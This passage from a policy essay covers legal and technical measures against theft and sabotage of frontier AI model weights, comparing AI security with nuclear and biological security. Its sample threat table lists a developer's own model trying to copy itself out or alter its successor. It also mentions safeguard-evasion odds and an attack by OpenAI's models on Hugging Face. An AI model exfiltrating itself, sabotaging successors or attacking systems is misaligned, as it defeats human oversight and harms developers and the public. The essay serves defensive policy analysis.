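California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection. A company may also leave out details if publishing them would weaken its security, so the published framework may be too vague for outsiders to judge.

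A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to have it promise less. If the company finds a promise too burdensome, it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The reporting rule has a larger gap, because a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to tell California about the theft itself. An earlier draft was stricter, but legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

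New York copied most of this, including the definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also pay for the office that oversees them and file a statement every two years naming their main owners. The ownership rule has some security value, because RAND's stricter measures include vetting investors who could influence a company. The Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade, has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore tighten its requirements without a new law.

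New York legislators also cut the RAISE Act's penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Neither New York's law nor California's mentions algorithmic insights.

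### Federal provisions

President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

In an order of June 2, 2026, Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage saying that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing". The tests don't measure how well a developer protects its model, so a company could cooperate fully and still store its weights carelessly.

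The government can also use export controls, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the order to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government can evidently stop a release, but it has not published a security standard that a developer could meet to avoid this. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

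Congress has approached AI security through defence purchasing. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, tampering and theft, and to apply them to contractors. These standards can bind a developer only through a contract, so the main penalty for violating them is losing the department's business. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres is not binding on private companies.

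### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to go further and rated each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Light |

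**Government-enforced standards** would need an act of Congress. An agency in the Commerce Department would sort developers into tiers, approve their security plans and inspect them, much as the chemical security programme did. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious breach, and federal hackers would test the most powerful models' defences. Sample fines start at $100,000 for poor paperwork and $10 million for the worst failures. Fines for the worst failures might grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the fine would take more than six months to reach that cap. The agency could also halt training, which would probably worry a company racing its competitors more than the fine would.

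Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest because it would cover every high-risk developer, including reluctant ones. They describe it as a defense against states, but the standards they suggest correspond to SL3 and SL4, so a company that met them could still have a model stolen by one of the most capable states.

**Authorisation for federal use** would extend the programme that approves cloud services for government agencies. The White House could start this without Congress by changing purchasing policy. Requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data, from SL1–3 for personnel records to SL5 for secret intelligence. The top requirement is stricter than anything in the first option, but it would apply only to developers that want to handle secret intelligence. A company that earned 2% of its revenue from federal agencies might give up those sales rather than rebuild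 its data centres.

Under **industry certification**, a consortium would write standards, accredit auditors and publish the names of companies that failed. Companies know their own systems better than an agency does, and might take rules more seriously if they had written them. But a consortium with voluntary membership would be tempted to keep its standards low enough for everyone to join. Mitch and colleagues point out that the industry bodies that police electric utilities and card payments depend on government-backed powers that AI companies' associations lack. They rate the burden as light in their summary but moderate in a later table.

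Under **voluntary cooperation**, companies would regulate themselves and the government would help with standards, intelligence, testing and staff checks. This option could begin soonest and would place no burden on a company that declined.

The ratings rightly depend heavily on coverage. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Four join a scheme that cuts their annual chance of theft to 1% each, while the fifth stays out and has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 23%. If the fifth company met the same standard, that chance would be about 5%. Most of the risk can therefore remain even when most companies join a voluntary scheme.

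### Does computation still track risk?

The first option needs a way to decide who must do what. Mitch and colleagues suggest basing this on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which they treat as a rough measure of its capabilities.

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | A plan to resist states, regular audits, government hacking tests, continuous reporting |
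| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan to meet basic standards, yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10^23 | Registration, basic standards, self-certification |

Engineers estimate the number of operations used to train a language model by multiplying its parameters by the tokens in its training data, then by six. The largest model in Anthropic's poisoning experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens, which gives roughly 2 × 10^22 operations and puts it in Tier 3. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach Tier 1.

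Computation is a useful measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts and can therefore protect the weights from the first day. A test of dangerous abilities cannot be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also estimate computation from chips and electricity. California's law requires the state to consider both early notice and outside verification when it reviews the law's definitions each year from 2027.

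But a fixed computation threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities every year. If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in a little over two years by one that needs 10^25, which would fall into Tier 2. Distillation can produce a capable small model even sooner. New York's original law covered models distilled at a cost of at least $5 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but the amended definition does not mention distillation. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more computing time for each answer, neither of which adds to the training total.

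Fixed thresholds also cover too many models. The EU code's lead drafters expected the strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the EU's threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the most advanced ones. They suggested raising the threshold, letting companies contest it and considering capabilities directly.

RAND's middle tier has the same problem. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^23 cost about $140,000. Tier 2 would therefore require yearly security audits of models that a university department could afford to train. Tier 1 has no upper limit, so a developer already in Tier 1 could use 100 times as much computation for its next model and still have the same duties.

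The two state laws would miss some dangerous models. They cover only models trained on broad data for general use, so they exclude specialised biology models, however much computation those take. Under the revenue test, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would not count as a large developer, even if a stolen copy of its model could do as much harm as a large developer's.

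The amount of computation used to train a model is still a reasonable basis for deciding who has to register, but not for deciding how much protection the model needs, which depends on what a thief could do with it. A regulator could set basic security requirements for training based on computation, then raise or lower them after testing the model. The June 2026 order already calls for capability tests, but only of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

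### Who defends a company against a foreign state?

US reactor operators do not have to defend against an enemy of the United States, because the government leaves that to its armed forces. AI law has no equivalent rule. The EU code comes closest because it names every major class of attacker except states, but a company that expects states to attack must still include them in its security goal.

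The reactor rule would be difficult to apply to AI developers because an army can block an invading force but can't keep a hacker out of a private company's server. A foreign service would probably try to steal a model secretly in peacetime, using the company's own network and staff. By the time the government could prove who took it, the copy would be abroad. Companies will therefore have to do most of the defending themselves, whoever is legally responsible, and the government can help most before an attack.

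**Intelligence.** Spy agencies may know which states are targeting AI models and what methods those states use. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details, which companies can often get themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Companies also deal with too many agencies. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single federal contact and more use of "tearlines", short extracts that leave out how an agency learned something. For example, an agency could warn developers about a fraudulent email campaign. They would search their systems for signs of it and report back even if they found nothing, and the agency would share the combined results. Security staff with clearances could receive fuller briefings but could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned.

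**Mock attacks.** Federal hacking teams can use classified reports to copy the methods of particular states, which commercial testers can't do. They can also run longer tests. Commercial tests usually last two to three months, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months testing a federal agency. But there are few federal teams, and CISA's teams lost staff in 2025. Giving five developers an eight-month test every year would keep more than three teams busy full-time. Companies may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a government that could later regulate them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with open exercises, in which the company's defenders watch the attack and learn from it as it happens.

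**Staff vetting.** The government could give AI researchers full security clearances, but only US citizens can hold them, and AI companies employ many foreigners. It could instead check researchers for links to foreign intelligence services and tell employers what it found, though this would probably require new legal authority. The simplest method would be to compare names with security databases and return a pass or a fail. The chemical security programme did this with a terrorist watchlist and identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to chemical sites. This method would miss spies with clean records, and an innocent researcher could lose a job because of an outdated entry without being told why.

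Companies can receive classified briefings on site only in rooms that meet government standards and have an agency's approval. Some older technology companies have such rooms, but newer AI developers may not. The government could share what it has learned from running isolated networks and help test chips that protect model weights while in use. These chips have not yet been proven at the scale of the largest AI data centres.

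Each kind of help gives the government some influence in return. It might ask for prompt reports of break-ins, early access to models, inspections, or limits on whom a company hires and where it builds. Defence contractors already accept similar terms, and one that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and all its classified work. If a developer came to depend on cleared staff and approved buildings, an official could put great pressure on it by threatening to withdraw the clearances or approvals. The official could use that pressure to make a careless company improve its security, but could also misuse it to get something unrelated to security, such as a say in what the model tells its users. Unlike a private understanding between officials and executives, a law that limited what the government could demand and let companies appeal would reduce that danger.

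### The dispute over compulsion

Opponents of regulation argue that it favours large companies. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% from one that brings in $100 million. Small defence contractors already complain that security rules keep them out of government work. The objection is serious for RAND's second tier, where a model might cost less to train than to audit, but much weaker for the first, since anyone who can pay for 10^26 operations can probably pay for guards and auditors too.

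Another argument against rules is that they would slow American research while Chinese developers carried on without them. Trump postponed signing an earlier, similar version of the June order because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House also said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The concern about speech applies far more to rules on a model's output than to rules on who may copy its weights. Strict security does delay experiments, but a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it, so the delay has to be weighed against the months of work the rival would gain from a theft.

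Mitch and colleagues also worry that officials may not understand AI systems well enough to keep the rules up to date, and that companies that resent the rules may do only what is on the checklist. Performance-based rules would help with both problems, but enforcing them takes even more expertise. The chemical programme built up a long backlog of unreviewed plans. Any agency that starts with too few specialists could do the same, although an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee.

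The case for requiring security by law is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that competition makes expensive promises hard to keep. The December 2026 assessments partly support this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below SL3 after several years of published commitments.

Those assessments do not prove that a law would have done better, because California's law has applied since January 2026 and the EU's duties since August 2025. But neither law sets a required level of protection, so the two are a poor test of laws that do set one. Mitch and colleagues conclude that the choice of approach should depend mainly on how much harm a government expects from a stolen or corrupted model. They think mandatory standards may be necessary if the harm could be catastrophic, while certification or cooperation may be enough if it is likely to be moderate.

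## Which measures carry over to AI and to dangerous biology?

A government that sets a required level of protection still has to choose the measures. Several writers on AI would start with those that nuclear power and aviation already use. Ortega groups these industries with risky biological research and frontier AI as "security-critical", because the worst failure in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. He infers that the older industries' incident-reporting rules are good templates for AI. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) recommends that AI companies learn from the industry groups that helped make aviation and nuclear power safer.

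Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue for defence in depth, citing a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up disabled two more, so only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Ee and colleagues see frontier AI as similar to other fields that rely on layered defences, because failures are serious, the systems are complex and nobody can predict everything that might go wrong.

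These comparisons are a good reason to take AI security seriously, but two equally dangerous industries can need different measures. Each measure works in its original industry because of some condition there. Stock accounting works for uranium, for example, because stealing a kilogram leaves the stock a kilogram short.

### Stated attackers and graded protection

A design basis threat is useful if someone with access to intelligence can describe the likely attackers and the operator can stop them. Both are broadly true of reactors, partly because the armed forces are responsible for any attack larger than the design basis threat. For AI, describing the attackers is easier than stopping them. RAND wrote its study partly because developers and policymakers had no shared language for threats and security outcomes, and its five classes of attacker are a good first draft of that description.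 But the attackers most able to steal model weights are states, and no company can yet keep out the best of them.

Pathogen laboratories meet the condition better, although US rules let each one decide which attackers to prepare for. DNA suppliers could also be given a specific attacker to prepare for, but it would be a dishonest customer instead of an intruder. A supplier might have to recognise a customer who gives a false identity, disguises a dangerous sequence and splits the order among three companies.

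Graded protection works for nuclear material because regulators can weigh it and its danger hardly changes from year to year. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) gives the Category I thresholds as 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. No comparable figure exists for an AI model. Its developer can make it more capable after training, and stealing it becomes less useful once someone publishes an equally capable one. Regulators could still grade models by testing what they can do, but would have to repeat the tests and be willing to lower grades as well as raise them. Grades for pathogens are fairly stable, but those for biological data are not.

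### Protection built into the design

A reactor's designer controls the whole layout, and the building will stand for decades, so a thick wall is worth building. Developers have similar control over a new data centre's rooms and network links, and some influence over its chips. They can also build in a limit on outgoing data. Without one, copying even terabytes of weights is trivial for someone with access, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out.

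Companies replace AI chips every few years, so a design mistake does not last as long as it would in a reactor. But they may have to buy the protection again with each generation of chips.

Architects can build barriers into a laboratory, but scientists usually can't make a dangerous organism harmless if stolen and still study what makes it dangerous. They can sometimes use a weakened strain, which would be of little use to a thief. Protection can also be built into equipment, such as a benchtop DNA synthesizer that runs only approved jobs.

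### The two-person rule and stock accounting

The two-person rule works if sensitive actions are few and the second person can recognise a wrong one. Suppose an AI developer has 500 researchers who each run 20 experiments a day that touch the weights. Reviewing each experiment for two minutes would take colleagues 333 hours a day, or about 42 full-time jobs, and tired reviewers would approve almost anything. If the rule covered only 50 actions a day, such as moving weights or changing the code of a major training run, the reviews would take less than two hours.

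For that short list, the rule could work better in AI than in a nuclear plant, because software can block an action until a second person approves it. That reviewer must be independent. If a developer's model writes a change to the code, another copy of that model is a poor reviewer because it may have the same flaws.

In a pathogen laboratory, a second person can stop someone from opening the wrong freezer but may not notice that a colleague has kept a drop of a culture. The two-person rule is therefore more useful for storage rooms than for daily work at the bench.

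Stock accounting works for toxins but fails for weights and live pathogens, because a thief can copy them. A register of every place a developer keeps its weights is still useful, since it may reveal a forgotten, unguarded copy.

Digital accounting detects tampering better than nuclear accounting does. A developer can compute a hash of a file of weights, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single number in the file. If the developer keeps the hash where an attacker can't reach it, comparing it with a newly computed one reveals tampering without the measurement error that limits uranium accounts. The comparison can't reveal corruption that happened before the developer computed the original hash, so it doesn't detect poisoned training data.

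### Mock attacks and licences

Regulators can test a defence with a mock attack if the testers can imitate real attackers without doing real harm. This is difficult at a reactor, where guards fire lasers instead of bullets and referees decide who has been hit. At an AI company, testers can attack the real network with real tools and try to steal a dummy file. They can also do this far more often than once every three years, as at reactors. If 100 independent attempts by one method all failed, a regulator could be 95% confident that the method succeeds less than about 3% of the time. Some methods a state might use, such as bribery and tampering with chips before delivery, are harder to imitate.

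Mock attacks would also work in biology. Researchers have already tested DNA suppliers with harmless fragments, and a tester could try to take a marked vial of harmless liquid from a laboratory. The US rules require laboratories to hold drills but let them design their own, so biology could adopt mock attacks with little change.

Licensing works if everyone needs permission to operate and nobody can escape notice. Mitch and colleagues observe that a nuclear company must have a licence to operate, whereas a contractor that dislikes the rules for classified work can give up the contracts. They also see the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, because a regulator could tailor its approach to each. Frontier training currently needs data centres too large to hide, so a licence could work for now. It would work less well if better methods let a small company train a dangerous model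 on rented computers. Governments can license laboratories that keep listed pathogens, but not everyone who understands the science.

Someone also has to check that licence holders comply. Mitch and colleagues give two examples of self-assessment failing. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to assess their own protection of medical records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as two-step logins.

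| Measure | Condition that makes it work | Does AI meet it? | Does dangerous biology meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | Someone can describe the attackers, and the operator can stop them | Partly; no company can stop the best state hackers | Yes for laboratories; for DNA suppliers the attacker is a customer |
| Graded protection | Regulators can measure the danger, and it is stable | Only if they keep repeating the tests | Yes for pathogens, poorly for data |
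| Built-in design | The designer controls something that will last | Yes for new data centres, partly for chips | Yes for buildings, rarely for organisms |
| Two-person rule | Sensitive actions are few and easy to recognise | Yes for a short list of actions | Yes for storage, poorly at the bench |
| Stock accounting | Theft leaves less behind | No, but hashes reveal tampering | Yes for toxins, no for live pathogens |
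| Mock attacks | Testers can imitate attackers harmlessly | Yes for hacking, less so for bribery | Yes, though US rules don't require realistic ones |
| Licensing | Nobody can operate unnoticed | Yes, while training needs huge data centres | Yes for listed pathogens, no for know-how |

### A sample design basis threat for AI

The draft below illustrates what a regulator might write for developers of the most dangerous models. The outside attackers in it match RAND's fourth class, which covers leading state hacking groups conducting routine operations. The attackers for theft and sabotage are almost identical in the US nuclear rule, but they differ for AI because a saboteur may never need to enter the company's network.

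| | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prevent | Anyone taking a usable copy of the weights, including a compressed or partial one | Anyone corrupting a model, its training data or its code without the developer finding out before release |
| Outside attackers | Up to 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, who know of software flaws that nobody has repaired | The same group, and anyone who can publish text that the developer might collect for training |
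| Inside help | One employee or contractor with access to the weights | One employee or contractor who can change the code or data |
| Suppliers | One compromised supplier of equipment, software or services | The same |
| AI systems | Attackers using any publicly available model; the developer's own model trying to copy itself out | The same attackers; the developer's own model trying to alter its successor |
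| Physical attack | Burglars who reach a server or storage drive | The loss of one data centre, after which the developer must be able to resume from a clean copy |
| Left to the government | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The same, and military attack |

The draft describes most attackers by what they can do. Corn warns in *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?* that rigid categories such as "nation-state vs criminal" can become limiting, and criminals with good AI tools may soon match some of today's state groups. The last row does depend on who the attacker is, because it divides responsibility between the company and the government.

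The draft's exact wording would determine which security measures a developer needs. If the developer must withstand one insider, a rule that two people approve each transfer of weights may be enough. If it must withstand two, it would need a third approver. The words "compressed or partial" would determine the limit on outgoing data. Suppose the smallest dangerous copy is 125 gigabytes, a sixteenth of a 2-terabyte model, and the developer can show that it discovers intruders within 30 days. The developer would then have to keep total outgoing data below about 4 gigabytes a day. If it needed 90 days to discover them, the limit would be about 1.4 gigabytes a day.

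The draft would also specify what mock attackers may use and set the same minimum for every developer of an equally dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not meet that minimum today, since outside assessors put them at or just below SL3 and these attackers correspond to SL4. A regulator would therefore need to set a deadline, as the NRC did in 2003 when it gave nuclear plants 18 months to prepare for a stronger threat.

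The draft doesn't specify how certain the protection has to be. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such operations would succeed, a regulator would need 29 full tests with no successful attack. If each test cost $10 million, the budget the draft allows the attackers, the total would be $290 million, and the company's defences would have changed long before the last test. In practice the regulator would have to test parts of the defence separately and rely on judgment for the rest.

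The draft also omits algorithmic insights, because no company can reliably prevent an employee from explaining an idea to a friend. These insights need a separate, less demanding standard that covers documents, code and former employees. The draft doesn't cover distillation by paying customers or decide which models are dangerous enough to be included. Its last row makes the government responsible for stopping the strongest attackers without establishing that the government can do so.

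### Which users must a model's safeguards withstand?

AI companies also train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and add filters that block dangerous answers. These safeguards are meant to stop attackers who already have permission to use the model. Calling them "strong" is as vague as calling a reactor well guarded, unless the company specifies which users they can withstand.

Ortega proposes that before releasing a frontier model, developers write a "national security case" that sets out a series of claims and the evidence for each. In his example, a developer claims that its model cannot help a technical user who is not a cybersecurity expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours.

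Ortega's example specifies the user's skill but not how long the user keeps trying. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard. A user who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of getting through, but one who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance. If the company closes each account after five suspicious requests, a user with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts and about a 10% chance. A safeguard that is adequate against a curious teenager could therefore be poor against a patient group.

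A fuller claim for biology might be that the safeguards will stop someone with a biology degree who has never worked with dangerous viruses and who spends three months trying with 20 accounts and every method published online. The company could then hire testers who fit that description. It would also have to decide what to claim about experts. A November 2026 article in AI Frontiers argued that most studies of AI and biological weapons look at how models help novices, although experts with AI assistance could be far more dangerous. Experts need less help, and their questions may look like a vaccine researcher's. A company that can't stop experts with filters could limit its most sensitive biological features to customers whose identity and employer it has checked.

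Which measures carry over also depends on what other barriers an attacker faces. Case Lackner and Kara held meetings between nuclear security specialists and AI companies in 2025. Participants thought AI would help attackers mainly to choose a nuclear site and plan the attack, by combining public documents too numerous and technical for most people to analyse unaided. But attackers would probably still have to enter the site, and someone who wanted a bomb would still need the material. Guards therefore provide a second layer of protection if the model's safeguards fail. Biology has fewer such barriers, especially for organisms found in nature, so models need stronger safeguards there.

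All these safeguards depend on the company keeping control of the model. A thief with the weights would have what RAND calls "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

### Stolen files and freely available models

Nuclear security includes recovering stolen material, but a copied file cannot be recovered. AI companies can still learn from how nuclear security prevents theft, and prevention matters more when recovery is impossible. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 41%. Cutting the annual chance to 2% reduces this to about 10%. Discovering a theft is still worthwhile, because the government can then warn likely victims and the developer can fix the security gap before the next model is ready.

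A harder objection is that strict protection may achieve very little if an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download for free, will soon be available. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models range from three to ten months.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Time for the leading open model to match an earlier frontier score | 93 days |
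| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability, combining many tests | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyberattack capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack capability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

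The shortest figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro and comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He put another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the four-month gap it reports as similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The cyberattack figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

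The results in *How far behind are open models?* suggest that public tests may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because some developers train on the published questions. The comparisons also exclude the leading companies' unreleased models. If a company's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one, a thief could gain those three months in addition to the measured gap.

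A few months can matter a lot for cyberattacks. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and companies need 60 days to fix the flaws. If an open model gains the same ability after 93 days, companies will have finished the repairs about a month earlier. If someone steals the new model on day 10, attackers will have 50 days to use it before the repairs are complete. They could also use it in secret, whereas defenders would know about an open release.

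The same four-month delay is less useful in biology, where a vaccine factory or a national system for screening DNA orders can take years to build. Keeping one company's weights secret also achieves little against biological threats unless other developers withhold models with the same ability or find safeguards that people can't remove. Semafor notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models.

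The lag also depends partly on security. US agencies accuse Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, of distilling American models. If they are right, better protection against distillation and the theft of methods could lengthen the lag. Open developers could also stop publishing their best models, as some companies already have.

Open-weight models weaken the case for protecting an older model from theft far more than the case for protecting it from sabotage. The EU's voluntary code relaxes both sets of requirements together. A regulator could instead relax only the theft requirements once an equally capable open-weight model appears, and keep the sabotage requirements until the developer retires its own model.

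### Threats that change faster than rules

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power, are probably the wrong place to look for methods. A new AI model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. The article recommends looking instead to finance, where each type of risk has one person responsible for watching it, and cybersecurity, which deals with deliberate attackers.

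This is a fair criticism of any rule that fixes technical details for a decade, as the chemical security programme's neglected cybersecurity guidance did. It applies less to a design basis threat, since the NRC can update the restricted details without rewriting its regulation. Nuclear security also deals with deliberate attackers, which nuclear safety mostly does not. An AI regulator could copy the NRC's structure and review attackers' capabilities every three months. The review would need experts, and it would need fixed dates because the NRC made major revisions only after attacks or intrusions.

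In biology, the threat changes partly because a person can do more each year. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that capabilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes are increasingly available to new actors through AI, cheaper DNA and laboratory automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. *Perspective*, a conference paper on AI and biology, argues that lists of known dangers will fail against newly designed pathogens. It recommends following cybersecurity, which moved from defending a perimeter to assuming that intruders are already inside.

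That assumption is useful for a company's network, where it leads to repeated checks on every user and device. It is less useful once a thief has the weights or someone has released a pathogen, because the most important loss has already happened. Both fields still need strong outer barriers around the few assets that nobody can recover once they get out.

### Whether the nuclear model distorts biosecurity

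In *The "Nuclearization" of Biology Is a Threat to Health and Security* (2009), Franz, Ehrlich and colleagues, five members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity writing in a personal capacity, made the best-known case against treating biology like nuclear weapons. They argued that nuclear controls had worked because bombs need rare materials and very expensive science. Biological agents are cheap and easy to get, and even secondary schools have some of the tools. They concluded that "nuclear counterproliferation and prevention strategies are not applicable to biology".

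They also warned that nobody can count the discoveries that too much regulation prevents. Rules aimed at perhaps one person in 10 million could discourage the research that produces vaccines and leave the country less able to survive an attack. Franz had commanded the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked, so he knew the burden of such rules firsthand but was not a neutral observer.

Corn describes a related argument from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that biosecurity inherited its focus on weapons from nuclear strategy. According to this argument, officials therefore tend to see either a catastrophic weapon or harmless research, and neglect dangers in between, such as laboratory accidents and the misuse of common tools.

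A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, draws a different lesson from nuclear history. It argues that the record of the US nuclear weapons programme, despite its extraordinary attention to safety and security, casts doubt on some scientists' belief that enough care could make research on dangerous pathogens safe enough for its benefits to justify the risks. It also describes a British woman who died of smallpox after the virus apparently reached her workplace through an air duct from a laboratory. On this view, some experiments should not be done, and the US government's July 2026 funding ban follows similar reasoning.

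Biology can be a misleading model for AI too. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that biology has decades of work on laboratory accidents and an international ban on biological weapons, while the risks of AI are poorly understood and "almost entirely theoretical". The risks are no longer almost entirely theoretical, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but AI still has nothing comparable to biologists' experience of disease outbreaks.

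Franz and colleagues are right about measures that depend on scarcity, such as counting vials of a common bacterium, though their argument is much weaker for smallpox. Their argument doesn't apply to measures that don't depend on scarcity, such as telling a laboratory which attackers to prepare for and then sending someone to try to steal a harmless vial.
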